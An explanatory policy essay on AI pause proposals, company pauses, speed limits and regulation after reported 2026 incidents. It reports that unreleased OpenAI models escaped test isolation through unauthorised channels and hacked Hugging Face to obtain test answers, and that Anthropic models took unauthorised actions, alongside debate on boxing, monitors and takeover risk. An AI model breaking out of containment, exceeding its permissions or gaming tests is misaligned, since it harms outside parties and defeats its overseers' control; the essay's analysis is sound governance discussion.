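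It is harder to inspect whether the people who approve decisions actually review them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals to pay in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, though Cigna disputed the report. Because a doctor had approved every refusal, all of them would have complied with a rule that required only a signature. Inspectors could check how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the machine. They could also insert deliberately wrong recommendations to see whether reviewers notice. None of these checks is technically difficult, but SB 947 doesn't require them.

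Open-weight models are the hardest case for any rule aimed at developers. Aguirre would give them no exemption and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Under that assumption, a strong general model would be unlikely to qualify as passive, so the rule would effectively ban publishing its weights. It would not affect copies people already have or models published in countries without the rule.

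His own plan also has a gap, because models trained with less than a threshold amount of compute would qualify for a safe harbour however autonomous they were. The threshold would be at most a tenth of his cap of 10^27 FLOP, so it could be as high as 10^26 FLOP, about 30 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

### How much a law could achieve

The best case for a tool-only law starts from the fact that it doesn't have to stop every hobbyist. Most businesses rent their AI from a fairly small number of large hosts, which have offices, bank accounts and a lot to lose. Governments could license these hosts on condition that they keep logs, verify who is behind each agent and require human approval for listed actions, such as moving large sums of money. Aguirre proposes that anyone running a model on roughly 1,000 H100 chips or more should have to report it, and the same threshold could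 define a large host.

Parts of a tool-only rule already appear in bills. The June draft of Warner's AI AGENT Act would have required providers to link each agent to a human operator and let users revoke its permissions, according to Paubox. Enforcement would have been weak, because the Federal Trade Commission could have removed a provider from its registry but couldn't have stopped platforms from dealing with that provider.

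Sceptics can answer that a licence for large hosts would drive the riskiest customers to small ones. A few chips are enough to run a strong open-weight model, and a company that wants an unsupervised agent could rent them abroad. Customers who stayed with a licensed host would find each approval a nuisance and look for ways to approve actions without reviewing them, because the people meant to supervise the machine would often gain the most from not doing it.

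The sceptics are probably right about a general ban on agents, since no definition separates the four products cleanly and customers would be trying to get around the law. They are less convincing about listed uses, where a fired worker, a refused patient or a rejected applicant has a reason to complain to the authorities. The authorities wouldn't have such informants for an agent that answers someone's email.

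Lawmakers could also put AI companies' own riskiest work on the list, such as letting an unreleased model run code for hours with nobody watching. Only a handful of companies do this at the frontier, and they already keep the transcripts an inspector would need. SB 947 and the military bills don't cover this work.

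## Proposals to pause or slow AI development

A tool-only law would leave developers free to train ever more powerful models. People who think the training itself is dangerous have asked developers to stop or slow it, first in 2023 and much more often in 2026.

### The requests, from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It requested a pause in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people have signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

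No leading lab paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also thought the letter lacked technical detail. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced his own AI company. None of the models released in those six months clearly surpassed GPT-4, but that was because a stronger model took longer than that to build, not because the labs had complied.

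In October 2025 the institute published its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The proposed ban was narrower than the 2023 letter's proposal, since ordinary AI development could continue, but it had no end date. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but no head of a leading AI company signed.

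Anthropic itself raised the idea of a pause or slowdown on 4 June 2026, five days before it released Fable 5, in a report called *When AI Builds Itself*. The report warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, could arrive within two years. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. Fudan University describes the report as a call for labs to slow down or pause, but the passage quoted by the Internet Governance Project (2026) says only that it would be good for the world to "have the option" to do so. Anthropic wanted labs in several countries to stop together and to be able to check on each other, because a lab that stopped alone would achieve much less.

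In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies also called for preparation. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down, as Lifland and colleagues recount. By September, some industry leaders were saying that they might have to. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought labs might need to slow development as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). Days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the whole industry must slow down.

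The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to repeat that check, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

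The accord created no new regulatory requirements and set no limit on the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The outside auditors could still matter for a later slowdown. Amodei regards evaluators inside the companies as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and a company that had let auditors in would find it harder to refuse them when they came to check on a pause.

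### What Anthropic's scaling policy promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known company attempt to specify in advance when it would pause. The first version came out in September 2023, three days before the six-month pause proposed in the open letter would have ended. It sorted models into safety levels with increasingly strict precautions, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for the precautions in place. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely.

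The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise and defined the triggers more precisely. If a model in training reached a listed ability, such as giving significant help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would stop training until its security was good enough. But it also had a broader exception. If another developer passed the same point without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the overall risk. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under the stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

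Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause alone. Anthropic now said it would delay development if it was both leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. The new policy also required regular risk reports. The one published in August found a pause unnecessary as long as Anthropic's safety measures held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

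There is no public sign that the promise caused Anthropic to pause while it was in force. All of the company's known pauses came after it dropped the promise. Incidents and outside pressure seem to have had more influence than the wording of the policy, which the company could rewrite whenever the policy became inconvenient.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work after their models reached outside systems in the summer of 2026. Anthropic also delayed a training run that November, although no incident had forced it to.

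| Company | What it stopped | When and for how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests of unreleased models' hacking ability | From 23 July; in-house tests only briefly | Checks that the tests were isolated |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in the summer; some still paused at the end of August | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes |
| OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August, with no single end date | Moving each job to a more secure environment |
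| OpenAI | RL on the newest models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence from smaller runs |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | New barriers; the run that caused the pause would not restart |
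| Anthropic | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI's August pause was more limited than it sounded. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training. But 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a sceptical Chinese report, pointed out that the two-week pause must have begun at least two weeks before the announcement. Some of the work had already resumed. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

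The September pause covered more work, but 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers continued as normal. It also reported that the company warned it might pause again.

Outsiders also had trouble telling who had paused. Anthropic was cutting back on several kinds of work at about the time it was arguing that it had no need to slow down. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after the July incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had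 stopped developing new features.

Anthropic's November delay, which postponed pretraining (the main training run), had a different purpose. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

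A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could tell the pause from a normal gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is a reasonable hope for a company with thousands of staff, but it does not replace an inspection. Some Chinese readers raised a similar doubt about OpenAI in August, suggesting that safety pauses could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

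All of these pauses were partial and affected only the company that chose them. They were closer to a factory stopping one production line for repairs than to the halt that the 2023 letter requested. They show that a frontier developer can stop important work for weeks and survive commercially. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the six-week delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

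### Whether a pause would erode

A pause would prevent a company from building its next model, whereas isolation never limited how capable that model could be. For some companies, a pause would be very expensive. OpenAI reportedly lost $12.3 billion from its operations in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week, on revenue of $6.7 billion. A company in that position depends on investors who expect better models. The argument is that if developers wouldn't accept the disadvantages of isolation, they would be unlikely to accept a pause for long.

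The usual reply is that developers never agreed to isolation, so their record is weak evidence of whether they would obey an agreement with penalties. The cost of a pause also depends on its design. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could stop frontier training by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. This would cost a company much less than shutting down, because it would still earn money from its existing models and would save what it now spends on training. The proposal has gaps, because companies could prepare training data in advance and their researchers could keep finding more efficient methods.

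Competition makes voluntary restraint harder. If Anthropic stopped for a year, OpenAI could take its customers, and if every American company stopped, a Chinese one could catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Companies can't easily solve this among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

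The campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for an international pause that China would also sign, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes. Because such a treaty would also bind rivals, a company that stops under it gives up progress but keeps its place in the market. This answers the objection about rivals only if someone can catch violators. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs, but research into better training methods would be much easier to hide.

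Exceptions could also weaken a pause without anyone formally ending it. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's 2024 policy contained an exception that applied if rivals were reckless, and that OpenAI added a similar one to its safety framework in April 2025. The military, medical researchers and AI safety researchers would request exceptions to a legal pause. Requests for safety research would be especially hard to judge, because many experiments that make a model safer also make it more capable.

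Publication might solve part of this problem. Lifland and colleagues propose setting aside some computing power for safety research and requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that secretly used this allowance to improve its models would then have to share the improvements with its competitors. A restriction can also survive exemptions. The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted more than three years even though about half the projects were exempted. Exemptions may be riskier for AI, since a single exempt training run could produce the model that the pause was supposed to prevent.

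The last part of the erosion argument is that the first company to restart would gain more with every month of a pause, because chip factories would keep producing and researchers would keep having ideas. If data centres kept expanding as fast as training compute has grown, the first training run after a one-year pause could be five times larger than the last one before it.

A simple condition describes the problem. A developer that cares only about money will keep to a pause while

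*p* × *L* > *G*(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is the cost of getting caught, and *G*(*t*) is what the developer would gain by secretly restarting after time *t*. Suppose the penalty is $50 billion and inspectors catch 60% of violators, for an expected penalty of $30 billion. If restarting would be worth $10 billion at the beginning and this doubles every year, cheating becomes profitable after about 19 months. Better inspectors who catch 90% of violators would extend this to about 26 months. That is a modest gain for a large improvement in enforcement, because the reward grows exponentially.

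These figures are invented, and governments also care about national security, which is harder to price. But the example shows why many supporters reply that a pause doesn't have to last forever. Nineteen months would be plenty if researchers needed one year to make the next generation of models safe, but far too short if they needed ten.

### A legal speed limit or a pause followed by a deal

Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, disagree largely because they give different answers to that question.

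In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

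In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of its benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei instead wants legislation that requires risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. The government could block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.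 Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project would go much further. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would give more time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal to slow down together. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

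Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the United States can't get enough time by acting alone. Amodei says little about international coordination in his second essay, though it was one of three steps in his first. If a year or two of slowdown is enough, a domestic speed limit might provide much of it, but a slowdown of a decade would depend almost entirely on China.

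Even by Amodei's standard, the speed limit looks weak. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Four months is about a third of the shorter period that Amodei hopes for. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

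Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other. The model also has to predict how much AI will speed up research, which nobody knows. It predicts an even smaller effect from Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

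A longer wait would have more effect. Lifland and colleagues suggested in the summer that companies should use in AI research only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, the reverse of the usual order. They also proposed requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to openly published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

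The two sides also disagree about what the government should measure. Amodei would let it block models that cross a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, because an auditor can count chips more reliably than anyone can judge whether a new kind of model is safe. A compute limit also gives officials less room than a safety judgement to punish a company they dislike, because it applies to every company in the same way. But it would slow down careful companies as much as reckless ones.

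Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, supports Amodei's proposals to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for the harm they cause. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", so he doubts the world benefits when Anthropic races to build superintelligence to set an example.

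OpenAI's position is now close to Amodei's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports joint action by the companies, together with government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring.

### Regulatory capture, futility and a view from China

Some critics see these proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competition. Sacks argued in June that Anthropic was comparing AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, and that it wanted rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals. Before he came to support pacing, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or to slow its competitors.

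Sacks's complaint is reasonable, because a large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a startup, but it fits some proposals better than others. A limit that applies only at the frontier hurts the leading companies most and gives smaller ones time to catch up. The complaint would be much stronger against a rule that required every developer of an open-weight model to get a licence.

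The Internet Governance Project, a research group, considers a pause futile. It argues that every major government and firm would have to take part, but each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Few would want foreign inspectors examining their most advanced hardware and software, and nobody could force a large country to comply. An effective pause would also require surveillance of computing around the world. Anthropic plans to research verification, but the group replies that knowing what to do isn't the obstacle. When it tried to help create a neutral international body to identify the culprits behind cyberattacks, it found that the hard part was getting rival governments to commit.

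That experience deserves weight, but the argument that no one can coerce a large country would also rule out the Montreal Protocol and arms control between superpowers, which large countries joined when they expected to benefit. The difficulty is that neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet concluded that it would benefit from a pause.

In a June analysis, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai note that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before it published its report, and a week after investors valued it at $965 billion. They think the report also served as advertising, because evidence that Claude might soon build its own successor is also evidence that Claude is very good. They object that Anthropic itself offered only a vague willingness to slow down.

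Anthropic has since delayed a training run, announcing the delay after its shares had started trading. This weakens the theory that the talk of slowing down was meant only to help sell the shares, but the share price has risen, so people who suspect a commercial motive are unlikely to change their minds.

The Fudan researchers' political objections are harder to answer. They argue that governments treat AI as a source of national power, so no state will choose to hold back. They also doubt that anyone could verify a pause, particularly in military work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The researchers point out that Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance applied to Americans, which gives people elsewhere little reason to trust its idea of safety.

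This is a university group's opinion, not the Chinese government's position. Lifland and many other supporters of a pause would also accept the group's conclusion that corporate promises achieve little without enforcement by states. In at least one small step between the governments, the White House moved in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each side gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, so it is a long way from an agreement to stop training.

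Other critics reject the premise. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and writer, called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned programming tools that people still supervised. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argued that current language models lack the understanding of the physical world that general intelligence requires. If they are right, a pause would delay useful products and prevent very little harm. The acceleration Amodei described in September weakens Marcus's objection, but AI that speeds up research under supervision is still different from AI that builds its successor alone.

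### A lawsuit seeking a halt

On 12 November 2026 a group of non-profits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, as Claims Journal reported. Their evidence includes statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

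The companies could appeal against a court-ordered pause, but unlike the summer's pauses, they couldn't lift it when they felt ready. A lawsuit is attractive to the non-profits because it doesn't require action from Congress or the White House, which are both reluctant. The companies would also find it hard to tell a judge that the risk is imaginary after their executives described it to investors as potentially catastrophic.

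Even so, the case looks difficult to win. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, but the harm these plaintiffs fear most lies in the future. A judge may also hesitate to halt a large part of an industry while legislators are still debating how to regulate it. If the suit succeeded, it would bind only the companies it names, and developers in China could continue as before.

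## What different camps conclude from the failure of isolation

Supporters of a pause often cite the failure of isolation, as do people who think a pause is hopeless. Within two weeks of OpenAI admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, different writers had used the incident to argue for giving defenders the strongest available models, putting monitors inside AI companies, and treating the companies like any other negligent firm.

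The camps reach different conclusions partly because they have different failures in mind. Developers never isolated the products they sold, which suggests a problem with their incentives. In July 2026, OpenAI's models also got past a barrier that did exist, which suggests that the models were very capable, the engineers were careless, or both.

### An enforced worldwide ban

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, note that labs let their models run code and read people's email, in far too many interactions for anyone to monitor. The book argues that a company that refused to allow this would only have left the future to a more reckless one.

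Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, concludes that neither companies nor single countries can solve the problem. He expects that Google would replace Demis Hassabis if Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, and he argues that a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built next door. He wants a treaty like the one MIRI drafted, with international supervision of specialised AI chips. If diplomacy failed, he thinks governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons.

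Many people who reject this conclusion accept the point about single companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%.

The argument is weakest when it moves from companies to governments, because governments compete too. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that leaders who understood the danger would comply out of fear for their own lives. But several heads of AI companies say that AI might kill everyone, and they build it anyway. A treaty might remove their excuse that rivals won't stop, but states would have to overcome the same mistrust of each other.

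Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that some state might gamble if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, which is much closer to that gamble than to the near-certain extinction they predict. The treaty therefore seems to depend on convincing leaders that extinction is nearly certain, which many worried experts don't believe.

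Their case would be weaker if developers kept strict isolation for years without a law, or if governments that fully accepted the danger raced anyway. OpenAI's return to offline training is a little evidence of the first. But Soares doesn't seem easily encouraged. When AI company employees published their letter on pacing in July, Alexander paraphrased his response as "too little, too late".

### Resilience and access for defenders

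Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued against restricting access before the incidents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject "nonproliferation", meaning any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh enforcement. A society that relied on nonproliferation would also have few other defences if a model leaked. Their follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), suggests that restrictions might gain a few months at most.

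They would invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would rely more on email filters and browser protections than on a model's refusals. They also want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids.

Kapoor and Narayanan's most interesting precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders adopted them and had an advantage because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough and that 15-year-olds could once bring down major websites.

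Narayanan and Kapoor endorse a mild form of isolation called "least privilege", a security rule under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. They object more to restricting who may use a model than to restricting what the model can reach.

Resilience works only if society survives the first serious failure and can learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because a badly behaved system would fail tests in less important settings first. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly steals them, and its owners shut it down and redesign it.

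The Hugging Face attack, in which models broke in to find test answers, was an uncomfortably close match. OpenAI then deactivated the research model involved, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but the test itself had caused the harm. An attack that did irreversible damage before anyone could respond would be much stronger evidence against their view.

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, goes further and calls all attempts at control futile, including export controls, kill switches and pauses. He argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that smaller open models can match frontier ones when given a better harness, the software that manages what a model sees and does. He says the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's vulnerability-finding results with a smaller, cheaper model. If attackers will have such tools anyway, restrictions mainly hurt defenders.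 When the leading American models wouldn't help Hugging Face analyse the attack, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

This argument works only if wider access helps defenders at least as much as attackers, and the Hugging Face example doesn't show that. As Alexander points out, the attack had already succeeded and ended when the Chinese model examined the records, and the model failed to identify the culprit. A restriction that delays attackers by several months is also not "futile" if defenders use the time. Schneier's case would be weaker if early access let maintainers fix most serious flaws before open models could exploit them.

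### Shaping what the system wants

On Nick Bostrom's view, the breach is little surprise and makes work on AI systems' motives more urgent. *Superintelligence* distinguishes capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Isolating a system, or "boxing" it, is a form of capability control, and so is a tripwire that shuts it down when it misbehaves. Bostrom thought such methods were temporary and auxiliary at best, because people will eventually want to use a superintelligence, and a clever enough system may get around its limits.

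Bostrom's approach depends on researchers learning to shape a system's motives, and confirming that they have succeeded, before the limits on it fail. The incidents of 2026 do little to support his case. By Anthropic's account, its models acted recklessly despite their training, and working isolation would have stopped them, so isolation, the auxiliary measure, might have made up for the failure of training, the main one. If more capable models repeatedly failed in this way while barriers held, that would suggest he had the priorities reversed.

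*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives restraint a larger role. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks safety depends on progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back development when necessary. His kind of restraint could mean waiting to build a system, whereas Bostrom's methods limit one that already exists. Waiting would help if the work on motives were late.

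### Oversight inside the companies

In *Control Failure*, Blaine Dillingham, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that approving each model before release, as regulators do with drugs, isn't enough. The attack began inside a lab, where the most capable and least restricted models exist before the public sees them. Dillingham wants continuous monitoring. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in the House, would license independent auditors but require only two audits a year.

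Full-time outside monitors would help only if they noticed trouble sooner than OpenAI's own staff, who took days, and if somebody had the power to act on their warnings. If a company with such monitors had a similar incident and they missed it, that would be strong evidence against the proposal. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch makes the useful suggestion of also requiring logs for untested models, so that companies could at least discover incidents right after they happen.

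Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks alarm leads regulators to the wrong remedies. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (2026), she says OpenAI described its failure in a way that advertised its models' power. The next day, two members of Congress presented the AI Kill Switch Act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, but Klonick thinks the problem was a company that disabled its safeguards and built its barrier badly. She would require incident reports, independent audits, security standards for testing, and liability for harm to outsiders. She also warns that a poor rule can be very hard to remove, as with website cookie notices.

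Klonick writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". Some evidence supports this. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack that the models had unnecessary access to a caching proxy, a server that stores copies of downloaded material. The Stack also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings after models escaped in earlier tests. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to get online. That account serves OpenAI's interests, but if it is accurate, the models had to get past at least some barriers. Klonick's description fits Anthropic's incidents better, because its tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Negligence would no longer be a good explanation if models broke out of a barrier that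 independent experts had inspected and approved.

The kill-switch bill came out of alarm about AI, but it would also make companies report safety incidents, which is one of the things Klonick wants. She and Dillingham want much the same oversight, although Dillingham sees a warning that people can't control AI and Klonick sees firms cutting corners. Legislators could require independent audits inside the labs without deciding which of them is right.

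### Did pessimism about isolation fulfil itself?

The forum critics who blame their own side for the lack of isolation accept Yudkowsky's argument that a box wouldn't hold a superintelligence forever. But they complain that he and others repeated the argument until boxing seemed pointless, so nobody demanded it.

One critic objected to treating every flawed precaution as worthless. An imperfect barrier might still slow a system down, reduce the damage or provide a warning. Researchers could also have studied a contained model and used what they learned to make later ones safer. The participant who had proposed a sandboxed model said that people who first dismissed the plan found it reasonable a few months later, compared with what companies were doing.

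Experts' pessimism about isolation could have mattered only if developers had been willing to listen to a more hopeful message. Even a supporter of the theory that it mattered admitted that OpenAI and other companies would probably have resisted isolation, because it limits what they can sell. Good evidence for the theory would be a record of a company that planned to keep a model offline and dropped the plan because experts called it useless, but no such record seems to be public.

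A campaign might have achieved more by focusing on testing, where developers already intended to isolate their models. For months, Anthropic wrongly believed its tests were offline, and outside pressure to check might have exposed the mistake sooner.

Schneier's claim that all control is futile could have a similar effect now. If legislators believe it, they won't try to control AI, and the absence of working controls will seem to prove him right.

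### Disagreements about facts, values and precedents

The camps mostly agree about how fast others catch up. Schneier puts the American companies' lead at a few months, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. Yudkowsky thinks that if one researcher missed a discovery, another would make it a few months later.

They disagree much more about whether governments could lengthen that delay. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, while Yudkowsky's plan relies on specialised chips as that bottleneck. The evidence favours Yudkowsky on training frontier models today, because so few companies can make the chips. It favours Kapoor and Narayanan on running existing models, and may come to favour them on training too as methods improve.

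Schneier agrees with Yudkowsky that regulation would have to be global, but he considers global regulation close to impossible in today's world. A working agreement between the United States and China to limit AI, even a modest one with inspections, would therefore be important evidence against Schneier's position. If both governments accepted the danger and still repeatedly failed to agree, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's.

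People also disagree about what the July incident means. The economist Tyler Cowen was somewhat reassured by how little harm it did. Alexander compared this to deciding that a hurricane isn't dangerous because its first cloud brought only light rain. He is right that one mild case is weak evidence about more capable models, although it does show that a loss of control isn't always catastrophic.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on values. Suppose a ten-year halt would lead to 50 million deaths (an invented number) that AI-designed medicines could have prevented. Someone who counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today would expect the halt to save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A far smaller reduction would be enough for someone who also counts future generations.

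Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude and have no solid basis. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Yudkowsky has libertarian sympathies too, and would generally let people buy a risky product if they understand the risk. But he thinks a product that could kill people on the other side of the planet calls for a treaty. Dario Amodei opposes a pause partly because the world would lose the benefits of AI, while Lifland and the AI Futures Project would accept a slowdown of many years.

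Writers often choose precedents according to the danger they have in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly about people misusing AI, so they look to fuzzers and to the failed American restrictions on encryption. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the AI itself, so they look to nuclear weapons. They cite the eight decades without a large-scale nuclear war, and they treat the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. That precedent applies less well once someone has copied a model, because bombing a facility doesn't recover the copy.

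A single precedent can support both sides. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which looks like a failure of the treaty. But if the treaty caused even half of that delay, a similar delay for superintelligence would give safety researchers the decade that some of them want. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that examples of countries keeping or breaking agreements no longer persuade anyone, and that people should instead ask which conditions lead to each outcome and whether those conditions hold for AI.
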